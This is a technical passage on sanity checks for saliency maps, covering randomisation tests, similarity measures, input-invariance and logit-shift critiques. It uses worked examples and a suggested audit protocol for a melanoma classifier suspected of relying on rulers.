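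The signed and absolute rank correlations can differ greatly. Suppose that randomisation turns the four-pixel map (3, −2, 1, 0) into (−3, 2, 1, 0). Without signs, both maps are (3, 2, 1, 0), so the absolute rank correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks are (4, 1, 3, 2) before and (1, 4, 3, 2) after. The differences are 3, −3, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 18, and the signed rank correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The pixel marked as the strongest evidence for melanoma is now marked as the strongest evidence against it, but a picture of the absolute values would look exactly the same.

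A correlation of −0.8 is an extreme case. The signed correlation averages 0 over the eight possible sign combinations of the three non-zero values, because reversing every sign reverses the order. The absolute correlation is 1 for all eight. So when randomisation scrambles the signs of a map but leaves the sizes unchanged, we should expect a signed correlation near 0 and an absolute correlation near 1.

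The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window over both maps and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Histograms of gradients capture outlines by recording the direction and strength of brightness changes in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. (These gradients are differences between neighbouring pixels of the map, not gradients of a logit.) Adebayo and colleagues used these two measures only for ImageNet photographs.

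To find out what a low value looks like, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero. This baseline is rather easy to exceed, though, because two maps of the same photograph can share its outlines and score far above zero even if neither contains anything a network has learned.

### Results for each method

The plain gradient passed both tests. Its maps changed when the weights were random and when the labels were random. SmoothGrad's maps also changed in the label test.

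Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. When the model was trained on permuted labels, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas became more scattered. But on Inception v3, not all four measures support this conclusion. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed, so an auditor who used only SSIM might have rejected Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large areas of zero, so many of the small windows that SSIM compares probably look alike whatever the weights are.

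Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results, like those in the four-pixel example. Their maps of a bird photograph still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The absolute rank correlation and both picture measures reflected this similarity, but the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, the signs likewise changed while the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

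Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed, however many layers they randomised. For an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, they found that the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a version with completely random weights. In the label test, the maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive values.

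The claim that guided backpropagation maps do not change at all is too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the maps did change when a network's early layers were random. They traced the discrepancy to a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps identical and had also affected guided Grad-CAM. A NIPS reviewer had already noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version appeared to match the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the other two maps, so its map should have been zero there too. It is unclear whether the bug also affected the X-ray example.

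The verdict survives the correction. With the bug fixed, randomising the last layer, which produces the logits, still leaves the guided backpropagation map unchanged.

The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three programs that find and label objects in photographs. One of them, EfficientDet-D0, contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify. It behaves like the plain gradient there, and it passed. On another, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM with the trained model's map and made the method look less sensitive to the weights than it was. The weight test used only 15 photographs, and much of the scoring was done by eye, but the paper's advice to test each combination of model and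 method separately seems sound. The clinic shouldn't rely on results from Inception v3 if its own classifier has a different design.

### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Gradient times input contains the photograph as a factor, and that factor stays the same when the weights change. Take four pixels from a lesion photograph, with one gradient from a trained network and one from a random network:

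| | White ruler | Lesion edge | Lesion centre | Black tick mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Trained gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Random gradient | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| Trained product | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random product | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |

The absolute rank correlation between the two gradients is −0.2, so the networks have little in common. Between the two products it is 1, because bright pixels have large absolute values and dark pixels have small ones in both. The signed rank correlation between the products is −0.8, as in the earlier example, so the products show the change of network only if their signs are kept.

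Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network by multiplying the same image by two different random vectors and measuring how similar the products were. The input dominated the product, especially in sparse images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are 0. A NIPS reviewer objected that the effect mainly held for MNIST, and that the real fault of these methods is that they treat black as special. The effect is probably weaker in photographs with few black pixels, though it is still present in the bird example.

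The formulas for a linear model f(x) = w·x show the effect. The plain gradient is w, so random weights give a map of white noise. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by its weight, so random weights give a noisy picture of the photograph minus the baseline. Using plain skin instead of black as the baseline would change which outlines persist, but the ruler and the lesion would still stand out from the surrounding skin.

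The formula that Adebayo and colleagues print for this case, (x − x̄) × w/2, where x̄ is the baseline, has an extra factor of one half because the integral contains wα where it should contain w. The gradient of a linear model is the same at every point of the path, so the correct result is (x − x̄) × w. For classifier A with a black baseline, completeness requires the values to add up to 2.1. The correct values, −0.6 and 2.7, do, but the halved ones add up to 1.05. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because halving every value doesn't change the order of the pixels or the look of the map.

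### Why an untrained network can outline a ruler

Adebayo and colleagues also wanted to know why edges are so prominent in the maps. They analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. It applies the filter at every position of a grey-scale image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's result at position (i, j). The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

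∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ

where k and l each run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The brightness of the image affects this gradient only by switching units on or off. In a uniform area all the units are in the same state, so the gradient has the same value at every pixel. It changes only where the pattern of active units changes, which tends to happen at edges.

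Suppose that a filter moves along a row of pixels that goes from a white ruler with brightness 0.9 to skin with brightness 0.5. The filter has arbitrary weights of −2 for the pixel on the left, 1 for the pixel itself and 1.5 for the pixel on the right.

| | Ruler | Ruler | Ruler | Skin | Skin | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Filter result | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
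| Unit active | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Away from the boundary between the ruler and the skin, the gradient is 0.5 on both sides. At the boundary it jumps, so the map traces the end of the ruler even though the network is untrained.

It is debatable how much this explains about real classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply when a network stacks many convolutional layers. One NIPS reviewer found the argument too loose, and another pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges describes it correctly. The plain gradient of a deep network also passes the weight test, so a tendency to show edges can't by itself make a method fail.

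The comparison with actual edge detectors is a more persuasive warning. An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output next to saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM. The detector's lines often fell on the labeled object, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation of the prediction.

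### Why guided backpropagation ignores the later layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in an untrained convolutional network with random weights, one hidden layer and many filters. This holds whichever class the map is computed for.

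This happens because guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so every filter that still contributes adds a bit of the image. At each small patch of the image, a filter is active only if the weighted sum of the patch's pixels is positive, which means that the filter matches the patch to some extent. The active filters differ from one another at random, but they all partly match the patch, so adding up enough of them cancels the random differences and leaves the patch. The ordinary gradient also adds up the active filters, but with the weights of the layer above, half of which are negative. The patch then cancels as well, leaving noise.

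This works with a realistic number of filters when the filters are small. For 3 by 3 filters with three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes in the whole image, so the random differences cancel much more slowly as units are added. Even with 70,000 hidden units, such a network produced a worse picture of a cat than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

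Guided backpropagation on a trained network returns only part of the photograph, because trained filters are not random. The first layer responds mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more. The result is a cleaned-up version of the photograph, which Nie and colleagues argue is almost the same for every class. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers, they found that the units in the first fully connected layer had very similar weight distributions. They concluded that going backwards from any of these units, or from any positively weighted mixture of them, gives nearly the same picture. The last two layers can contribute only such a mixture.

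Their experiments fit this account. VGG-16 with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers gave almost the same guided backpropagation map as the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, while randomising a layer in the last convolutional block left it clean. In another experiment, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

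Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger family of methods. One of these, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. One popular rule divides each share in proportion to the positive contributions only, so every step multiplies a list of shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices tends towards rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every list of shares into a multiple of the same list.

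A network with two units per layer shows this. Suppose that in every layer the first unit passes 60% of its share to the first unit in the layer below and 40% to the second, while the second unit passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second. The map for melanoma starts with the whole score on the first unit, and the map for benign starts with the whole score on the second.

| Layers passed | Melanoma map | Benign map |
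|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its size with each layer. After five layers a viewer could not tell the maps apart, although they are supposed to explain opposite diagnoses. The ordinary gradient does not have this problem because its tables contain negative numbers, which can keep different starting points from converging.

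Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in three real networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. They started the backward calculation from pairs of random vectors and tracked the cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For nearly all the methods with modified rules, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 by the early layers. These methods also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

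An auditor can run this last comparison without randomising anything, but it can mislead when there are only two classes. If a classifier's benign logit is roughly its melanoma logit with the sign reversed, even the plain gradient gives roughly the same absolute values for both, so only the signed maps can show a difference.

Sign also matters in the weight test. When the matrices used in the backward pass have collapsed to rank 1, the last layer can still rescale the map or reverse all its signs. A reversal would move a signed correlation from 1 to −1, suggesting a large change when only the map's colours have swapped. For some methods, Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

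DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It compares the photograph with a reference image and sends the differences back through the network, tracking positive and negative contributions and letting each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the rest. Although DeepLIFT passed this test, it has other problems. In ReLU networks without added constants, and with a reference of zero, one version is the same as gradient times input, so its maps also resemble the photograph.

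Theories of this behaviour are still developing. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains it by the backward signal becoming more aligned with the input from layer to layer. The paper claims to make milder assumptions than Nie and colleagues and better predictions than the rank-1 account. Under this theory, the maps do change if changing the weights destroys the alignment.

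### What follows from a fail and from a pass

Adebayo and colleagues state the logic of a fail in general terms. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output as it was, and a user should reject a method if one of its invariances conflicts with the task. A map that ignores the trained weights therefore cannot settle the ruler question. (Even this use of the results is in dispute, since Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments.)

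Failing the test makes a method unsuitable only for tasks that depend on what the model learned, or on the part of it that the test randomised. Guided backpropagation could still show which edges pass through a network's early filters. Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map without information from the later layers may be good enough for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because simple, local features already predict the disease and it affects the whole brain.

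Passing the test proves much less than failing it. For example, a faulty program might compute classifier A's gradient correctly but swap the two values, producing the map (3, −2). Random weights change this map completely, so it passes the test, but an auditor who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the score reacts most strongly to the lesion. One of the NIPS reviewers wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

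For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the verdict depends on how the auditor uses the map. An auditor who looks only at absolute values might not notice if the map came from a random network. Adding up the signed values on the ruler uses information that did change with the weights. Computing the same total for several randomised copies of the classifier is a useful check, because a total that is typical of random networks is no evidence that the trained one learned to use rulers.

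## How to interpret a pass or a fail on the randomisation tests

Two auditors can run the weight test on the same classifier, with the same kind of saliency map, and reach opposite verdicts. A fail can become a pass if an auditor changes any one of the measure used to compare the maps, whether the maps' values keep their signs, the order in which the layers are randomised, or the kind of photograph used.

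### How the similarity measure changes the verdict

Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as a pass, although its SSIM scores in their own results placed it among the failing methods. A more recent and starker case comes from *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which describes a small vision transformer for medical images that makes its own map from the evidence each of 196 image patches adds to the class score. Angelakis replaced all the weights with random ones and compared the maps of 28 images before and after.

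| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The top-10% overlap is the share of one map's top 10% of patches, ranked by value, that are also in the other map's top 10%. Two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.10. The model's own map hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity, but almost none of its top patches stayed in the top 10%.

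Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive values. The maps (10, 11, 12, 13) and (13, 12, 11, 10) rank the four patches in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1. But their cosine similarity is 524/534 ≈ 0.98, because the differences between the values are small compared with their mean of 11.5.

Integrated gradients has twice the overlap of the model's own map, so the overlap column does not support Angelakis's conclusion that integrated gradients responds most clearly to the weights by every measure. With 28 images, small differences in the table mean little. For the ruler question, overlap is probably the most relevant column, because a ruler covers only a few patches and an auditor looks at the brightest ones.

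Even a well-chosen measure has a flaw, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. A program that ignored the classifier and printed random numbers would pass the weight test with a nearly perfect score, because no two of its maps would resemble each other. The formula for SSIM shows why. Within one window of the two maps,

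SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)/(m₁² + m₂² + C₁) × (2c + C₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + C₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the maps' average values, v₁ and v₂ their variances, c their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get a second factor of 0.50. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is 0 and the factor drops to 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that no map can be expected to score lower than this unless its covariance with the original is negative, and they show the same for rank correlation.

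The plain gradient fluctuates so much in deep ReLU networks that it behaves rather like noise. Its good result in 2018 may therefore partly reflect this noise rather than sensitivity to the weights, and the similarity score can't distinguish the two.

### Signs, and the photograph inside the map

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded to the 2018 results in a short note that year. According to Binder and colleagues, the two showed that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and warned against expecting the map to change completely. Adebayo and colleagues' signed rank correlations support the point about signs, but a map of absolute values still looks much the same after randomisation.

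In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the remaining similarity comes from the photograph. They removed the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between the photograph and the baseline, which left only the average gradient along the path. They then randomised an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws per layer. Without the factor, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was almost half its value with the factor. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised, so an auditor who used only that measure would have missed the photograph's effect on the map.

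In a text classifier, the map changed after randomisation both with and without the factor. The program represents each word by a long list of numbers and adds up the map values for those numbers, so the effect of the factor probably cancels out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions of the map. The version without the factor is useful for checking whether an outline comes from the photograph, but it loses completeness.

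Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class, so the photograph still contributes to the map, and then compare the classes' scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps its value in the melanoma map only if its melanoma score is the highest positive score or the lowest negative score of any class. A pixel that scores 0.9 for melanoma and 1.2 for another class is set to 0 because it supports the other class more.

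On VGG-19, the resulting map went almost blank when any layer was randomised, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird in the photograph. With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel stays in the map with probability 1/k. Their rule for negative scores roughly doubles this when there are many classes, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes about one pixel in 500 should remain. In a trained network, the gradient of the predicted class is correlated with the photograph, and more of the map remains.

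The fix has much less effect on the clinic's classifier, which has only two classes. If the two classes' scores were random and independent, three quarters of the pixels would remain. If the benign logit is the melanoma logit with its sign reversed, the fix leaves the melanoma map unchanged. Gupta and Arora's evidence also consists mostly of example pictures. A map that goes blank under random weights depends on the weights, but the pixels that remain in the trained network's map may still not be the ones the network uses.

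### How much a faithful map should change

Cascading randomisation starts at the last layer and leaves the trained lower layers in place for most of the test. Binder and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful map should then change only in part. They write the classifier as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the upper part, which now has random weights. Suppose that φ does not respond to a patch of smooth skin. Then f does not respond to it either, whatever g does with the output of φ. A faithful map gives the patch a value near 0 both before and after, and these shared zeros keep the two maps similar.

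One experiment randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, using five different random draws, and computed LRP maps. The maps still marked a lake surface and a stretch of grass as irrelevant and still showed the outline of a fish.

Strong activations also tend to stay important. Imagine a unit in the first random layer that takes input from two groups of lower units. One group responds strongly to the ruler's tick marks and the other weakly to skin, and every activation in the ruler group is at least K times as large as every activation in the skin group. The unit multiplies each activation by a random weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and adds up the products. The skin group's total will usually be much the smaller of the two. If the ruler group's total is positive, the probability that the skin group's total exceeds it is at most

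½ − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(n_ruler/n_skin))

where n_ruler and n_skin are the numbers of units in each group. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many skin units it is still only 9%. The ruler therefore dominates in most random networks, and a map of absolute values will tend to show it. The proof covers a single unit, but Binder and colleagues found that the maps of whole networks look consistent with it. The random weights do decide whether the ruler counts for or against a class, so we should still expect the signs to change.

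Maps for ResNets can also stay similar after randomisation because of skip connections. These add a copy of a layer's input to its output, so randomising the layer's weights affects only part of the sum. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. A nearly unchanged map is the correct result in this case, because the model had mostly stayed the same.

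One suggestion is that randomising from the first layer upwards might work better, because it removes the features that cause the strong activations. But the order also determines which part of the network is being tested. Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but not on the last one, so it can pass when randomisation starts at the first layer and fail when it starts at the last. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier treats a ruler in the image as evidence of melanoma needs the result for the last layer, whatever the result from the first layer upwards.

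### Why the photographs matter

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that outlines the digit is correct for a trained network, but the map for a network with random weights may well outline it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that this similarity comes from the task and is not evidence against the method that produced the maps. They suspect the same of ImageNet, where photographs often show a single object in the centre.

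In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the auditor uses for the test. The remedy is to average over different tasks t that could involve the same image x:

effect of the model = Σₜ Pr(t | x) × (map of the network trained on t − map of a random network)

The original tests used only the natural task for each image. Yona and Greenfeld designed others in which the correct map can't simply be the whole content of the picture:

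- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from cut ones. Its guided backpropagation map for a complete digit looked very different from a random network's map.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object that it needed.
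- They joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. A ResNet-18 that they trained further on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its map for that example lay on the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of the ResNet before the extra training, covered both photographs.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed in all these experiments. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, and the criterion is lenient because a method can pass if its map responds to training on just one of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that a test both methods pass may be too weak to help choose between them.

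Their result is compatible with the earlier failures. The random networks in these experiments differed from the trained ones in every layer, including the early layers, which guided backpropagation maps do depend on. If the early layers learn to filter out the baboon, the maps can leave it out and still fail to distinguish the evidence for two classes. For clinical use, the design of the experiments is more useful than their result, because a photo of a lesion with a ruler beside it also contains two objects.

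### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the weight test. To reduce the advantage of noisy maps, the smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomised one.

The averaging considerably raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to account for a fairly small part of the differences between methods.

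The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and computes the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative increase, (H after − H before)/H before, when all the weights become random. If the trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, H is 0.325 (with natural logarithms). If the random network's map has half its pixels in each bin, H is 0.693 and the score is 1.13. A positive score means that the map has become more disordered, which is what Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful one.

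Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, the reverse of the 2018 result. A map of random numbers scored lower than in the original test, as it should, but it did not always rank last.

The entropy also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If the trained network's map highlights the ruler and the random network's map highlights an equally large and bright patch of skin, the score is 0 even though the two maps highlight different parts of the image.

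Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves, from 0 to 1, on whether their results stay the same under small disturbances and change under large ones. In all 16 comparisons, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original, though often by less than the margin of error. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, so none of the three tests is very reliable.

### What survives of the original claim

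The critics (Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues) accept the tests' principle that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on. The finding that guided backpropagation does not depend on the last layer of a standard ReLU network also stands. Binder and colleagues' argument gives a reason to expect some similarity between maps before and after randomisation, but it does not account for a map that doesn't change at all.

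Similarity scores are not a sound basis for ranking methods. Binder and colleagues would use the score only to decide whether randomisation changes the map at all. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested pass by that criterion, because every map changed to some degree once the whole network was randomised.

Other ways of scoring maps can produce the opposite ranking. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared methods on 566 ImageNet photographs in *Hidden Monotonicity*. Their six scores cover the effect of altering the highlighted pixels, overlap with the object, and stability under small changes. Guided backpropagation beat integrated gradients on all six, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The comparison was not quite fair, because they chose the layer for guided backpropagation on separate validation images but ran integrated gradients with default settings. However, Binder and colleagues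 had already found a similar pattern when they blurred the highlighted regions.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a map that traces the object's outline in every network will score well for overlap with the object, and covering the outline may also lower the class score. Neither result shows that the map distinguishes evidence for melanoma from evidence for a benign mole.

### A protocol for the clinic

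No published standard covers all these choices. The procedure below combines parts of the work above, and any numbers without a named source are rules of thumb.

1. Before looking at any maps, fix the method, the layer, the baseline and the score to explain. Keep the signs. For each photograph, compute the ruler share, which is the sum of the signed values on the ruler divided by the sum of absolute values over the whole map. The division is necessary because random weights change the scale of the logits.

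2. Use at least 100 photographs with rulers. Published tests range from a single image to 1,000, and results from the low end are fragile.

3. Randomise the last layer alone, and separately the whole network. Run the test from the first layer upwards as well if time allows. Each time, check how strongly the new logits correlate with the old ones across photographs, because a map should stay similar if the model's output does.

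4. Repeat each randomisation with at least 19 seeds, meaning 19 separate draws of random weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used ten per layer, which is enough to see the spread. With 19, the trained classifier is one of 20 networks, and if it were no different from the others, its average ruler share would be the highest only one time in 20.

5. Compare the maps by signed rank correlation, absolute rank correlation and top-10% overlap. Add SSIM as a record of how alike the pictures look, after dividing each map by the square root of its average squared value. Binder and colleagues advise against dividing by the largest value, which varies too much from map to map. Do not rely on cosine similarity for maps without negative values.

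6. Run controls. A map of random numbers shows the lowest similarity to expect, and an edge detector shows how much of the map the photograph alone could produce. Then compare the trained classifier's map with its map for a copy of the photograph with barely visible noise. If those two already have little in common, a low similarity after randomisation is no evidence of sensitivity to the weights, and the comparison needs maps averaged over 50 noisy copies. For integrated gradients, repeat the test without the factor for the photograph.

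7. If training is possible, paste rulers at random into lesion photographs. Train one network to detect the ruler and another to classify the lesion, and check that the map moves from one object to the other.

8. Count the result as a pass only if the map changes clearly more under random weights than under the barely visible noise. Treat the ruler share as evidence only if it also lies outside the range of the random networks. Report every measure, including those that disagree, with the spread over seeds and over photographs given separately, along with the network design, the distribution of the random weights and the order of the layers.

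## Testing whether a map is stable when the prediction does not change

The randomisation tests change what the model has learned and check that the map changes too. An auditor can also change something that makes no difference to the prediction and check whether the map stays the same. If a clinic stores its photographs in a different format and the classifier gives the same answers, the ruler should not disappear from the map.

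### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared pairs of networks that give the same answers to differently encoded images. The second network receives every image with a constant m added to it. To compensate, each unit in its first layer has a different bias, the constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. The bias changes from b to b − w·m, so the unit computes

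w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

From there on, the two networks are identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

A linear model with weights (2, −1) shows which methods meet it. The input is (1, 1) and the shift is (1, 1).

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Model | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
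| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Both values double here, so a rescaled picture would look the same, but in other cases the picture changes. Suppose the clinic stores brightness as −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The dark lesion with a ruler goes from (0.3, 0.9) to (−0.7, −0.1), and classifier A needs a constant of 2 instead of 1 to keep its melanoma logit at 3.1. Before the change, gradient times input gave (−0.6, 2.7), with the ruler as the main evidence for melanoma. Now it gives (1.4, −0.3), and the ruler counts slightly against melanoma.

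Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits with these same two encodings and a network that was 98.3% accurate on both. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, and gradient times input failed. SmoothGrad got the same result as whichever method it averaged. Passing is only weak evidence in favor of guided backpropagation, since its maps also stay the same when the last layer is random.

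Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on the baseline. It failed with a baseline of zeros, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. It passed when the baseline was the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which is black in both. The choice matters in practice because many programs subtract the average colour from a photograph before the network receives it. An auditor who then uses a baseline of zeros may believe they are comparing the photograph with black when they are comparing it with a uniform grey.

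Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every digit. Integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard showed up in the map. With another faint pattern, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. But their black baseline was still a uniform image, while an empty image in the new encoding would contain the pattern. If the baseline is shifted in the same way as the input images, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the map, whatever the pattern. The failure therefore seems to come from the choice of baseline more than from the formula. Auditors can only make this correction if they know how the supplier prepared the images. Normalising the data can undo a constant shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it does not protect against every other transformation.

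### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem that affects even the plain gradient. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

new logitᵢ(x) = logitᵢ(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator of each softmax probability, and every term of the sum in its denominator, by e^g(x), so the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

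For classifier A, let g(x) = −3x₂. The melanoma logit becomes 1 − 2x₁ and the benign logit becomes 2 − 3x₂. The classifier relies on the ruler as much as before, but the gradient of its melanoma logit is now (−2, 0), so the map no longer shows the ruler. Adding 3x₂ to both logits of classifier B makes the ruler appear on its map, even though B does not use rulers.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on a full-sized network, a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. An alteration of this kind strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

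A network can have such a common term without anyone adding it to mislead. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not constrain how a common shift of the logits relates to the features of an image, because the shift has no effect on the classifier's output. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks still look sensible because a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. If so, hairs could stand out in the melanoma logit's map because they are common in photographs of melanomas, even if they are equally common in photographs of benign moles and don't help to tell the two apart.

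To test the idea, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 whose logits measured typicality better or worse, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradients picked out irrelevant pixels more accurately when the logits measured typicality well than when they measured it badly. This supports the idea, though the experiment can't show what happens in ordinary training. They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

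### How far probability gradients solve the problem

Switching from the logit to the probability removes the common term. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows how this works for Grad-CAM. Before the method sets negative values to zero, the map for the probability of class c is

map for p_c = p_c × Σₖ pₖ × (logit map of c − logit map of k)

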